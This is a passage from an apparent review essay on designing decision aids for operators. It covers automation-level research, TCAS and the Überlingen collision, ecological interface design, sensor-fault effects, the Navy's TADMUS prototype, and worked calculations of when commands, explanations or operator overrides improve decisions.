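The experiments measured performance in too many different ways to average the scores directly, so the researchers calculated Kendall's tau for each one. Tau is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. Here, +1 would mean that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 would mean that it worsened with every increase. The average tau was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 for performance when it failed and people had to take over. Awareness of the situation also tended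 to fall as automation increased, with an average tau of −0.29. Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls.

In the six experiments that compared help with analysis and help with choosing an action, the averages were more extreme, at +0.68 and −0.90. The meta-analysis therefore identified the step from telling operators the situation to telling them what action to take as a critical boundary. It recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever taking over from failed automation is a serious concern.

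The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It describes people who have to carry on after the aid has stopped working, not people who receive wrong advice. Only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey's group, appear to have measured this. In the 2012 experiment, the students who had received recommendations recovered their manual skills just as well as those who had received only diagnoses. The problem appeared in the group whose aid carried out the actions. That is a reason to keep operators in practice at running the system, but it is little evidence on whether a screen should display a diagnosis or a recommendation.

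Most of the participants were also students or other novices. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, measures and results did not support such a strong conclusion. Three of the four people who wrote the reply had also worked on the meta-analysis.

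The disagreement is partly about method. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on simple tasks can predict performance in a complex plant, because they think the two differ in kind and not only in degree. If they are right, more laboratory studies won't settle what a control room should display. But their own result is also hard to interpret, because a study that finds no effect may have been unable to detect one. An experienced crew might catch errors that a student would miss, but it might also have learned over many years to trust its equipment. Neither side's evidence rules out the other's view, and designers should not treat the 2014 averages as measurements of how professional operators will behave.

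### Why collision warnings are commands

The best argument for telling operators only what to do comes from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which most large passenger aircraft carry. It sends radio signals to other aircraft's transponders and uses the replies to estimate their distance and altitude. If another aircraft may come too close, TCAS first announces "traffic, traffic" and highlights that aircraft on a screen. If the danger continues, it announces a command such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend" and gives a target rate of climb or descent, without explaining why.

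According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), the system issues its command about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. It assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds, and it normally commands a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 25 seconds left, a pilot who responds in five seconds can move the aircraft about 460 feet, allowing for acceleration. Spending another ten seconds on an explanation would reduce that to about 210 feet.

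Besides saving time, commands can coordinate two pilots' actions. If each pilot saw a perfect status display and made a sensible choice, both might still climb, because the right choice depends on what the other pilot is going to do, which the display cannot show. The two TCAS units prevent this by exchanging signals so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

Pilots also can't reliably check the command by looking out of the window. At night or in cloud they may see nothing, or see the wrong aircraft. The TCAS screen shows bearing too imprecisely for them to steer by it. The usual argument for status displays depends on the operator having independent evidence good enough to catch an error, which pilots often lack in this situation.

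The earlier TCAS warning is a status display, which lets the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. The crew therefore already knows the general problem when the command comes. The only thing missing is an explanation of why this crew should climb and not descend.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS units. Germany's accident investigation bureau (2004) reconstructed the last minute before the collision.

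Both units announced traffic 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, an air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two stations, noticed that the aircraft were at the same altitude and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after that, the Tupolev's TCAS commanded a climb and the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the system was commanding a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew continued to descend, and the controller, who did not know what TCAS had commanded, repeated his instruction.

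The two TCAS commands were compatible, and the aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed them. The failure to do so was therefore underreliance, which the experiments on wrong advice don't cover. An aid that encourages people to question its commands will sometimes lead them to reject a correct one.

The Tupolev's crew received two contradictory commands, one from the controller and one from a machine, and neither came with an explanation. A message such as "climb: other aircraft descending" would have told them something the controller didn't know, and it might have changed their minds. But they would have had to notice it, believe it and switch from descending to climbing within half a minute, while the controller urged them to descend.

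A clear rule about which command has priority would have been quicker to apply, but the investigators found that the existing rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had already narrowly missed each other in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend against a TCAS command to climb. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures in 2003 so that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it. A later version of the software also made the system better at reversing its commands when one aircraft does not comply.

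Pilots don't always follow the system's commands, even when no controller has told them to do otherwise. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that in the Boston area, only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the system assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Some of the last group had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to follow the command.

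These pilots may often have been right that there was no danger, since TCAS has to issue commands in many encounters that would have ended safely anyway. But TCAS coordinates the commands it gives the two crews, so a pilot who moves the wrong way makes the other crew's command less useful. The argument for obedience also supports automating the response, and Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself.

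### Time pressure without a reliable aid

The case for commands in TCAS does not extend to every urgent decision. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, accepted that a high level of automation is often best for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail. But she advised against it in time-critical work with many changing constraints, such as air traffic control and military command, because an aid cannot be perfectly reliable there.

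One of Cummings's examples was the Patriot air-defence missile. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq, killing three aircrew. Cummings pointed to confusing displays and to operators who lacked training in a complex system and had about ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. The time pressure was similar to that of a collision warning, but the judgement was harder. TCAS needs distances and altitudes, which the other aircraft's equipment helps it to measure, while a missile battery has to infer whether an aircraft is an enemy. An unnecessary climb also usually does little harm, but nobody can undo an unnecessary missile launch.

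Operators under time pressure are less able to correct an aid's errors, so those errors matter more. An operator with ten seconds to act may do better with a command than with a status display, but still do far too badly for the system to be safe. The designer then needs to find more time or a better source of evidence, because neither display will solve the problem.

### How reliable does a command have to be?

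The choice depends on how much a command gains when the aid is right and how much it loses when the aid is wrong. Let *r* be the proportion of occasions on which the aid is right. Let *G* be the improvement in correct decisions from using a command instead of a status display on those occasions, and *L* the reduction in correct decisions when the aid is wrong. The command display produces more correct decisions overall if

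*r* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *L*,

which means that *r* has to be greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the aid is right, operators decide correctly 98% of the time with a command and 94% with a status display. When the aid is wrong, they decide correctly 30% of the time with a command and 60% with a status display. *G* is then 4 percentage points and *L* is 30, so the command is better if the aid is right more than about 88% of the time.

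| How often the aid is right | Correct decisions with a command | Correct decisions with a status display |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| 95% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 93.7% |

So an experiment with an 80% reliable aid could favour the status display even if the command would be better in a system that rarely fails. A command can therefore be worthwhile even when the aid is imperfect, although Sarter and Schroeder's advice, read literally, rules this out.

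The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. If following a wrong command causes ten times as much harm as failing to act on a right one, *L* effectively becomes 300, and the threshold rises from 88% to almost 99%. A naval officer who might fire on an airliner faces this kind of imbalance. The threshold can also change as the aid improves, because people become less likely to catch its errors. A designer therefore can't safely apply the figures for wrong advice from a test with an unreliable aid to a reliable one.

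Less time has the opposite effect. Suppose that operators have only a few seconds, so that with a status display they decide correctly 70% of the time when the aid is right and 35% when it is wrong, while the figures for the command stay the same. *G* rises to 28 and *L* falls to 5, and the command is better whenever the aid is right more than about 15% of the time. An aid with accuracy near 15% would be useless with either display. So when operators have no time to think, a status display slows them down and gives them almost no protection against the aid's errors.

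Independent checks determine the size of *L*. Pilots in icing conditions can feel the aircraft, and a plant operator can often compare a diagnosis with several gauges, so a status display gives them a real chance of catching an error. When an aid derives a diagnosis from hundreds of readings and shows only the diagnosis, operators have no such chance, and *L* is smaller. The main remaining reason to prefer the diagnosis is that the operator may have information that the aid lacks, for instance that a pump is under repair.

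## Can a display interpret data without hiding them?

Some designers draw measurements so that the operator can see what they mean and still read the values. The operator then does not have to work out a leak from gauges alone or rely on a "probable leak" message with no data to check it against. The best-known method is ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed for industrial plants in the 1980s. The name comes from ecological psychology, the study of how people perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. An ecological display shows the limits and relations that govern a system, such as the temperature at which its water boils, and leaves the decision to the operator.

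### Drawing the boiling line

In the coolant example, the operator had to look up a boiling point in a steam table and subtract. A graph with temperature on the horizontal axis and pressure on the vertical axis can replace both steps. A curve copied from the steam table marks the boiling point at each pressure, with liquid water to its left and steam to its right. A dot shows the coolant's present temperature and pressure, and a trail behind it shows their earlier values.

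An hour ago the dot was at 550°F and 2,250 psi, 104 degrees to the left of the curve. As the pressure fell, the dot moved straight down and reached the curve at about 1,030 psi. It is now at 1,000 psi, just past the curve.

The designer can add a second curve 50 degrees to the left of the boiling curve, using the margin in the regulator's 1979 rule on when operators could stop the emergency pumps. If the pressure fell at a steady rate, the dot crossed this second curve after about 35 minutes, at 1,530 psi, and reached the boiling curve after about 58 minutes. An operator watching the graph would have had more than 20 minutes' warning.

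The trail also helps with diagnosis. The dot moves right when the coolant overheats and down when it loses pressure. The graph doesn't show the cause, because a stuck valve and a broken pipe would both move the dot down. But it depends only on the steam table, not on any theory of leaks.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1988), in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, wanted displays to support three ways of working without forcing people into a more demanding one than the task needs. On the graph, operators can use skill to steer the dot away from the curve almost by eye. They can also apply a rule, such as keeping the pumps on while the dot is to the right of the second curve, which is the only way of working that a bare command supports. When neither skill nor rules are enough, they can use their knowledge of the plant to reason about why the dot is moving.

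### A display of the whole plant

More ambitious displays combine many more measurements. Moray and colleagues tested one for the NRC in the 1990s. It plotted readings from 35 sensors on a diagram of the Rankine cycle, in which a nuclear plant turns water into steam, drives a turbine with it, condenses it and pumps it back. A line joined the readings, forming a familiar shape when the plant was working normally and a distorted one when there was a fault.

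The researchers compared this display with a set of gauges, and with gauges plus a graph of pressure against temperature. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators watched nine recorded events, such as a loss of coolant, and tried to detect and diagnose them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a review of what happens when instruments or displays fail, reports that all three groups tended to do better with the Rankine display. Because the participants only watched the events, the experiment can't show whether the display would have helped them control the plant.

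The review also cites later research in which graphical displays helped operators, especially with events that nobody had anticipated. Ecological design should have its largest advantage in such events, because a boiling curve remains valid even in an accident no programmer foresaw. The general size of the advantage is harder to estimate. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of the method since 1992 and found that designers had used it in different ways, so a good result for one "ecological" display may be weak evidence about another.

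### When a sensor fails

Moray's experiment also exposed a weakness in the display. In one of the nine events, the plant was normal but a failed pressure sensor read zero. That one reading distorted the line so much that the shape no longer had any physical meaning. With gauges, the operator would still have had 34 good readings. Moray and colleagues warned that such displays "can fail in catastrophic ways", and that this may be especially dangerous in large systems whose parts affect each other.

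At least an operator can see that a collapsed diagram is wrong. A display can also spread a fault in a way that looks normal. Suppose a tank has one pipe in and one pipe out, and holds 100 gallons for every inch of depth. The designer has sensors for the level and the outflow, and calculates the inflow:

inflow = outflow + rate at which the volume in the tank is rising.

Inflow and outflow are both really 500 gallons a minute, so the level is steady. Then the level sensor starts to drift upwards by an inch a minute. The display calculates an inflow of 500 + 100 = 600 gallons a minute. It shows a rising tank with more water going in than coming out, which is consistent but false.

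If the designer had installed a sensor for the inflow, it would still read 500. The level would appear to rise although the flows were equal, so the operator could see that something was wrong with the instruments. The equation links three quantities, and it can only be used to check the readings if all three are measured, because a value calculated from the other two will always agree with them.

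Reising and Sanderson tested this with 44 students who ran a simulated pasteuriser and had to diagnose faults in either the process or the sensors. Half had an ecological display and half an ordinary diagram of pipes and instruments. Within each half, some had a full set of sensors and others had a minimal set, with calculated values filling the gaps. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, students with the ecological display and the full set of sensors did best, while those with the ecological display and the minimal set did worse than both groups with the ordinary diagram. Only the best group diagnosed more than half of the faults correctly.

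Sensors can also be noisy without failing. St-Cyr and Vicente had students control a simulated heating system, using either a plain diagram or a diagram with ecological graphics. In one experiment, they gave the students 60 trials with the noise typical of industrial sensors, then raised it in steps to ten times that level. Students took longer to stabilise the system as the noise increased, and the effect was greater with the graphics. When St-Cyr added noise to only some of the sensors, which is more realistic, performance got worse with the graphics but not with the plain diagram. The graphics group had been using the shapes to control the system, and the noise distorted them. These results compare how much each group's performance declined, so the graphics group could still have performed better than the other group if it started far enough ahead.

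### Protecting the display from bad data

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review recommends keeping graphical displays and reducing the errors that bad sensors can cause in them. Software can compare a reading with those of other sensors, or with a value calculated from a model of the plant, and flag any disagreement. Designers can draw calculated values differently from measured ones, so that an operator looking at the tank knows that no instrument is measuring the inflow. They can also install more sensors and train operators on examples of failure.

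A designer could plot a separate dot on the boiling graph for each of the three thermometers. Dots close together would suggest that the instruments are working, while one dot well away from the other two would suggest that its thermometer is faulty. A single dot showing the average would hide that disagreement.

Experienced crews can find faulty readings if they have others to compare them with. At the Halden research centre in Norway, two crews handled simulated reactor accidents, some with missing or incorrect readings. They noticed the problem in most scenarios, usually because someone pointed out a suspicious value and the crew compared it with other instruments. Sometimes they opened a valve and saw that a reading did not change as it should. They were more likely to miss a bad reading when busy with another part of the accident or with the details of a procedure.

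Two crews are too few for statistical conclusions, but their method depends on access to individual readings, which is a reason to keep the gauges available behind an ecological display even if operators rarely look at them. Their method also suggests that the student experiments exaggerate the danger, since students know less about which readings should agree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cautions that most of those experiments used simple systems and people with little training.

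### One route or every route

A command display can leave all the data visible too. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested whether an ecological display leads to better decisions than a command when both show the same map. At Delft University of Technology, eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator from one waypoint to the next, avoiding areas of bad weather and watching their reserve fuel. Each pilot used three displays:

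- a plain map with the helicopter, the waypoints and the weather
- the same map with a suggested route, the shortest safe one with a single turn
- the same map with every safe single-turn route.

The last display showed the routes as an area in which the pilot could safely place the turn. It also drew ellipses around the direct path. An ellipse has the property that the distance from one focus to any point on the curve, and on to the other focus, is always the same. With the helicopter at one focus and the waypoint at the other, every turning point on a given ellipse therefore costs the same extra distance. If the waypoint is *D* kilometres away, the ellipse for *k* extra kilometres contains the points where

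distance to the turn + distance from the turn to the waypoint = *D* + *k*.

For a waypoint 10 km away, a pilot willing to fly 1 km further can go up to about 2.3 km to the side of the direct path. For a pilot willing to fly 4 km further, the limit is about 4.9 km. The display drew ellipses for 1, 2, 3 and 4 extra kilometres, so a pilot could compare detours without calculating their lengths.

Friesen and colleagues also included situations that the software couldn't handle. In one, the best route passed through a gap between two weather areas, which needed two turns. In the other, new weather appeared on the map but the software ignored it when calculating routes. The number of pilots who chose the best route was as follows:

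| Situation | Plain map | Suggested route | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap that needs two turns | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather that the software ignores | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Total | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant. The difference in the second row is in the same direction but isn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

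The pilots with a suggested route had the same map as the others, so they could see the gap just as well. Showing the data was therefore not enough to protect them, which agrees with the earlier experiments in which people neglected status information once they had a recommendation. In the second situation, the suggested route ran through the new weather. No pilot followed it into the weather, but half still took the longer way around, on the side the suggestion favoured.

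The display of all routes also contained an error in this situation, because the area it marked as safe included some routes through the new weather. The ellipses were still correct, since they depended only on the positions of the helicopter and the waypoint, so pilots could ignore the marked area and keep using them. The Rankine display lacked this protection because all its readings fed into one shape. A designer can limit the damage from a fault by keeping the parts of a display independent.

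These results give ecological design only limited support. The display of all routes avoided the harm that the suggested route caused, but pilots did no better with it than with the plain map. Some said it was hard to learn and took too much work, and some never used it to set a turning point. The suggested route also helped pilots on the course without unexpected weather. With it, they never overestimated how far their fuel would take them, but they did so four times with the plain map and five times with the display of all routes.

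The pilots preferred the suggested route overall, even for the situation in which it was wrong. They may have liked that it took less effort, or not realized that they had chosen badly. Either way, if a designer had asked them which display to install, they would have picked the one with which they made the worst decisions.

### Training and screen space

The Delft pilots already knew ordinary maps and had little time to learn the ellipses. More practice might have given the new display an advantage, but a helicopter pilot also has both hands on the controls and little attention to spare. The time spent learning an unfamiliar display is easier to justify for a plant operator who will use it every day for years. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, an article that draws partly on its authors' own designs, acknowledges misconceptions and several usability concerns about the approach.

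Keeping everything visible also takes up room, and extra information can distract people. In *Seeing the woods for the trees* (Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples, 2017), 31 students handled simulated wind alarms on a railway. They compared the wind speed with a limit to decide whether each alarm was genuine, then set a speed restriction for the train. One group had only the information these tasks required. The others also had details such as ice warnings, wind alarms elsewhere and, in one group, the wind speed at a neighbouring station. Students performed better with only the required information.

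This is a reason not to put every available reading on the screen, but a weaker reason to avoid a graph that replaces two gauges and a table. A designer can reduce the conflict by always showing the relations that matter and providing the other values on request. Requests must be quick, though, or busy operators will not make them.

### The Vincennes and the Navy's prototype

A display can draw settled knowledge, such as a steam table or the geometry of an ellipse, but many important decisions depend on things that nobody can draw this way, such as another person's intentions. On 3 July 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner that he believed was about to attack. All 290 people on board died. A year earlier the captain of another American warship, the USS Stark, did not fire on an approaching aircraft that he thought was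 harmless. It attacked and killed many of his crew.

The two accidents led the Navy to start TADMUS, the programme on tactical decisions under stress that produced the prototype described earlier. The accidents were opposite errors, so making captains more cautious or more willing to fire would have prevented one at the risk of repeating the other. Captains needed to be better at telling the two situations apart.

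Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why this is difficult. Officers would ideally use about a dozen pieces of information to judge an aircraft, and most of them are ambiguous. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet might be, but many fly in between. An aircraft that slows down may be preparing to aim a weapon or may have an innocent reason. One that does not respond to radio warnings may be hostile or may lack the equipment to hear them.

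An officer might have to keep track of all this for several aircraft at once. In tests with existing equipment, experienced officers confused one contact's number with another's, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also kept their first opinion of a contact whatever happened afterwards. A display can reduce the memory errors by showing each contact's history, but that alone won't make officers reconsider an opinion.

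The prototype had six panels, or modules:

| Module | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | The contact's current position, speed and altitude, and the prototype's assessment of it |
| Track history | Its past movements, with the range of its weapons and of the ship's own |
| Response manager | Actions required by standing orders, and when each would work |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the assessment, and the assumptions behind it |
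| Comparison to normal values | Which readings were typical of a threat or a non-threat |
| Priority list and alerts | All contacts that needed attention, in order of importance |

The track history is close to an ecological display because it shows a physical limit. An officer could see at a glance whether the aircraft was near enough to hit the ship and whether the ship could hit the aircraft. Missile range indicates only what a pilot can do, so the designers relied on the basis for assessment to address what the pilot wants to do.

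### Evidence, counter-evidence and assumptions

The designers based this module on research into how people reason when the facts conflict. People tend to construct a story that accounts for the evidence, then explain away whatever doesn't fit. The module constructed a story for each possible conclusion and showed what an officer would have to assume in order to believe it. For an invented contact, it might have contained the following:

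| | Threat | Non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | Flying at 9,000 feet towards the ship; has not answered warnings | Speed typical of an airliner |
| Counter-evidence | Speed typical of an airliner | Flying at 9,000 feet towards the ship; has not answered warnings |
| Assumptions | It is carrying a weapon | It is descending to land; the pilot can't hear the warnings |

Both columns contain the same evidence, and only the assumptions are new. The assumptions suggest what to find out next, which a bare assessment such as "threat" would not do. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) give the example of a commander who sees that "threat" depends on the aircraft carrying a weapon, and sends a friendly aircraft to look.

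The module also listed missing information, which is easy to overlook. The designers had some evidence that this kind of display could help. In a 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts, displays that made uncertainty explicit reduced the analysts' tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed. Researchers have since applied a similar idea to AI aids that present evidence for and against a choice.

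The designers also had to choose how to display the raw data officers had asked for. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, showed experienced officers several possible designs. One was a graph of altitude against speed, divided into regions for airliners, helicopters, fighters and other types. The contact appeared as a symbol with a trail, so an officer could see which region it was in and read its altitude and speed from the axes. Another was a grid whose cells were coded to show whether each reading fitted a type of aircraft, and officers could click to see the exact value.

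The prototype the Navy tested used coded squares, and officers could see the value behind each one by moving the cursor over it. For a radar signal, it might show the radar model, the aircraft that carries it and the missile to expect. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers liked having the data without having to ask a colleague, which they often would not have had time to do in the busiest moments.

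### Testing the prototype

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team handled four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with its usual equipment and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in total. The missions involved many ambiguous contacts and little time.

The researchers asked each team at set points which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts with the prototype early and midway through a mission. There was no real difference late in the mission, perhaps because the dangerous contacts were obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings to aircraft as without it, though several experts argued that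 a warning can be provocative and that withholding one is sometimes right.

The officers' conversations provide more specific evidence. About 20% of what they said to each other was to clarify something. With the prototype, they had less need to clarify a contact's speed, altitude or radar signals, all of which it displayed. The prototype was not linked to the map, and they clarified a contact's location on the map just as often as before. If the officers had improved only because they were trying harder with new equipment, they would probably have needed less clarification about location too.

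The test doesn't show which module produced the benefit, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately. Officers looked mostly at the modules meant for quick decisions, which is consistent with an earlier analysis of how they assess situations. In that analysis, 87% of the work was matching the situation to something familiar, and only 12% was constructing a story to explain it. Officers rated the basis for assessment as helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, but there is no direct evidence that it improved their decisions or would have prevented another incident like the Vincennes.

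Morrison and colleagues dropped the module with the coded squares from the next version because officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended. But the officers had often consulted the radar details behind the squares, so the raw data were apparently more useful here than the interpretation.

The evaluation also compared the prototype with having no such aid, so it can't show whether a simple recommendation would have worked as well. It didn't report separate results for cases where the prototype assessed a contact wrongly, which is when the counter-evidence would matter most.

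### Explanations without advice

Researchers developing displays for air combat went further and left out the recommendation. Their displays showed the type, speed and direction of hostile aircraft. Some versions also used text, graphics or both to explain the danger by describing where each aircraft could fire a missile and how likely the missile was to succeed. Participants had to decide which of three aircraft was the greatest threat, in scenarios the researchers had developed with Royal Air Force crews.

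Participants with little trust in the system made fewer correct decisions, particularly when the explanation was only text. Participants given explanations remembered the hostile aircraft less well than those given none, possibly because the explanations took attention away from the aircraft.

In a second experiment, participants judged whether explanations were correct, and they failed to identify incorrect ones presented as text. A false sentence about a missile's range can still read well. The Navy's list of evidence was also mostly text, so an officer would have had to look up the reading behind each line to catch an error.

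## Why should an aid explain its reasoning to the operator?

Explanations take time to read and can be wrong, and in the air-combat experiments people failed to notice errors in written ones. A designer therefore needs a good reason to include them. The usual argument has four premises:

1. The aid is sometimes wrong.
2. The operator sometimes knows something relevant that the aid does not.
3. The operator answers for the result.
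4. Without reasons, the operator can only accept the advice or reject it whole.

If all four are true, an operator who isn't given the aid's reasoning is responsible for its errors but has no good way to catch them.

Suppose that an aid recommends halving a patient's dose of an antibiotic. The doctor has just heard that the laboratory mixed up that morning's blood samples. If the recommendation is based on a blood test showing poor kidney function, the doctor should get a new test before acting on it. If it is based on the patient taking another drug that interacts with the antibiotic, the mix-up is irrelevant. The doctor has information that the aid lacks, but can't tell whether it matters without knowing the reason for the recommendation.

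Few people dispute that aids make mistakes or that operators sometimes know more. Designers often rely on operators' knowledge. Bainbridge (1983), for example, discusses automated plants in which a person is expected to take over when conditions become abnormal. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems*, treat the designer, like the operator, as one of the parties that control a plant. The designer makes decisions years in advance, for faults that someone foresaw. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted designers to share their reasons so that operators could adapt when something unforeseen happened. If the operators at Three Mile Island had known the assumption about leaks behind their training, they might have realised that it did not fit what they were seeing.

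Operators who aren't given reasons still have some basis for judging advice, so the claim that they can only accept or reject it whole is too strong if it means they have none. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), suggests that they might notice that an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or remember the situations in which the machine usually fails. They can also solve the problem themselves and compare answers, though this saves them no work. It is more defensible to say that operators without reasons are worse at choosing which advice to reject, and can't easily correct advice that is partly wrong.

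### When does overriding the aid help?

Whether an operator improves on the aid depends on four quantities:

- *a* is how often the aid is right.
- *h* is the proportion of wrong advice that the operator rejects.
- *f* is the proportion of right advice that the operator rejects.
- *q* is how often the operator gets the right answer after rejecting the aid's advice.

An operator who always accepts the advice is right with probability *a*. Overriding does better only if

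(1 − *a*) × *h* × *q* > *a* × *f* × (1 − *q*).

The left side is the proportion of decisions in which the operator corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the proportion in which the operator replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

For example, suppose that the aid is right 90% of the time and the operator is right 80% of the time after rejecting its advice. Then *h* must be more than 2.25 times *f*. Over 1,000 decisions, three operators might do as follows:

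| Operator | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0 | 0 | 900 (90%) |
| Rejects 50% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice | 40 | 9 | 931 (93.1%) |
| Rejects 50% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice | 40 | 54 | 886 (88.6%) |

The last two operators catch the aid's errors equally well, but one of them rejects so much good advice as to do worse than someone who never checks.

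The figure of 2.25 is the aid's odds of being right, 9 to 1, divided by the operator's, 4 to 1. A less accurate operator can therefore still improve on the aid, but only by choosing carefully when to override it. If the aid is right 99% of the time, *h* must be almost 25 times *f*. An operator who rejects 5% of right advice then can't do better than one who accepts all advice, even by catching every error.

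The calculation assumes that there are several possible answers and that an operator who rejects the advice then works out an answer. An operator who rejects correct advice may therefore still reach the same answer. If there are only two answers, such as "threat" and "non-threat", rejecting one means choosing the other, so every rejection of correct advice causes an error. With a 90% reliable aid, *h* then has to be more than nine times *f*.

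The calculation also assumes that *q* is the same whether the aid was right or wrong, but aids may fail mostly on difficult cases, where operators also do worse. If the operator finds the right answer only 60% of the time after rejecting wrong advice, but 80% of the time after rejecting right advice, *h* must be more than three times *f*. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and ignores the time spent checking.

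### What an explanation has to change

An explanation is worth including if it raises *h* enough to outweigh any increase in *f*. With the figures above, rejecting another 10% of wrong advice raises the operator's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while rejecting another 10% of right advice lowers it by 1.8 points.

An explanation can also reduce *f*. A doctor who knows about the mixed-up samples but not the aid's reasons might reject all of that morning's advice, including the good advice about drug interactions. If the aid gave its reasons, the doctor could reject only the advice that depended on the blood tests.

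Telling operators to be more suspicious does not have the same effect as an explanation, which is supposed to improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Woods describes the task using signal detection theory, which separates this ability from the amount of evidence operators need before rejecting advice. A warning mainly lowers the amount of evidence they need, so they reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. In the standard version of the theory, if the operator who rejects 50% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice became suspicious enough to reject 30% of right advice, they would also reject about 87% of wrong advice. Accuracy would still fall from 93.1% to about 91.5%.

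An explanation may instead simply make the advice more convincing. Suppose the same operator reads persuasive explanations and now rejects none of the right advice, but only 20% of the wrong advice. Accuracy falls to 91.6%, although the operator agrees with the aid more often and probably feels more confident. A designer who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the explanations had worked.

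Reasons could also help after the operator has rejected the advice, by raising *q*. Woods quotes a complaint about a program for laying out computer chips. When it leaves five wires unconnected, the engineer who has to finish the job doesn't know why the program placed the parts as it did, and so has to rethink the whole layout. An engineer who knew the reasons might be able to change one decision and keep the rest. In the example, raising *q* from 80% to 90% would increase the more selective operator's accuracy from 93.1% to about 94%.

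### Responsibility without authority

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation had created more and more jobs in which operators have a lot of responsibility and little to do. Advice without reasons can put these operators in what Woods calls a double bind, in which they are responsible for a decision that the machine makes in practice.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes how operators can be blamed after something has gone wrong. People can blame an operator for rejecting advice that turned out to be right, or for following advice that turned out to be wrong. They can even blame an operator who rightly doubted the advice but failed to find a better solution. The people judging the decision know the outcome, which the operator didn't know when making it.

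Operators in this position may stop using their knowledge of the individual case to judge the machine's output. Woods suggests that some will always find grounds to reject it, and others will always accept it because the consequences for them of wrongly overriding it would be too severe. In the formula, *h* and *f* then both approach either 100% or zero.

According to Woods, someone who refers a problem to a human specialist generally hands over both the authority and the responsibility. A computer can't take responsibility, so the operator keeps it and needs some real control over the decision.

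Woods and colleagues describe a similar conflict at a nuclear plant whose managers, after Three Mile Island, required workers to follow written procedures word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and getting permission to change them was slow. Workers were at fault whether they departed from a bad procedure or followed it with bad results. They developed an unofficial way of working, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". To do this, a worker has to know the purpose of the instruction.

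Explanations only partly resolve the double bind. They can give an operator grounds for overriding the aid and a way to defend that decision later. But an operator who saw the reasons and still accepted wrong advice may get more blame, because the error will look obvious in hindsight. Managers also have to give operators the time to read the reasons and the authority to act on them.

### Technicians as data-gatherers

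*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports a study in which technicians diagnosed faults with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a problem. The technicians supplied data in response to the program's prompts, and the program produced the diagnosis. Technicians who wanted to reason about the fault had to do so separately from the program.

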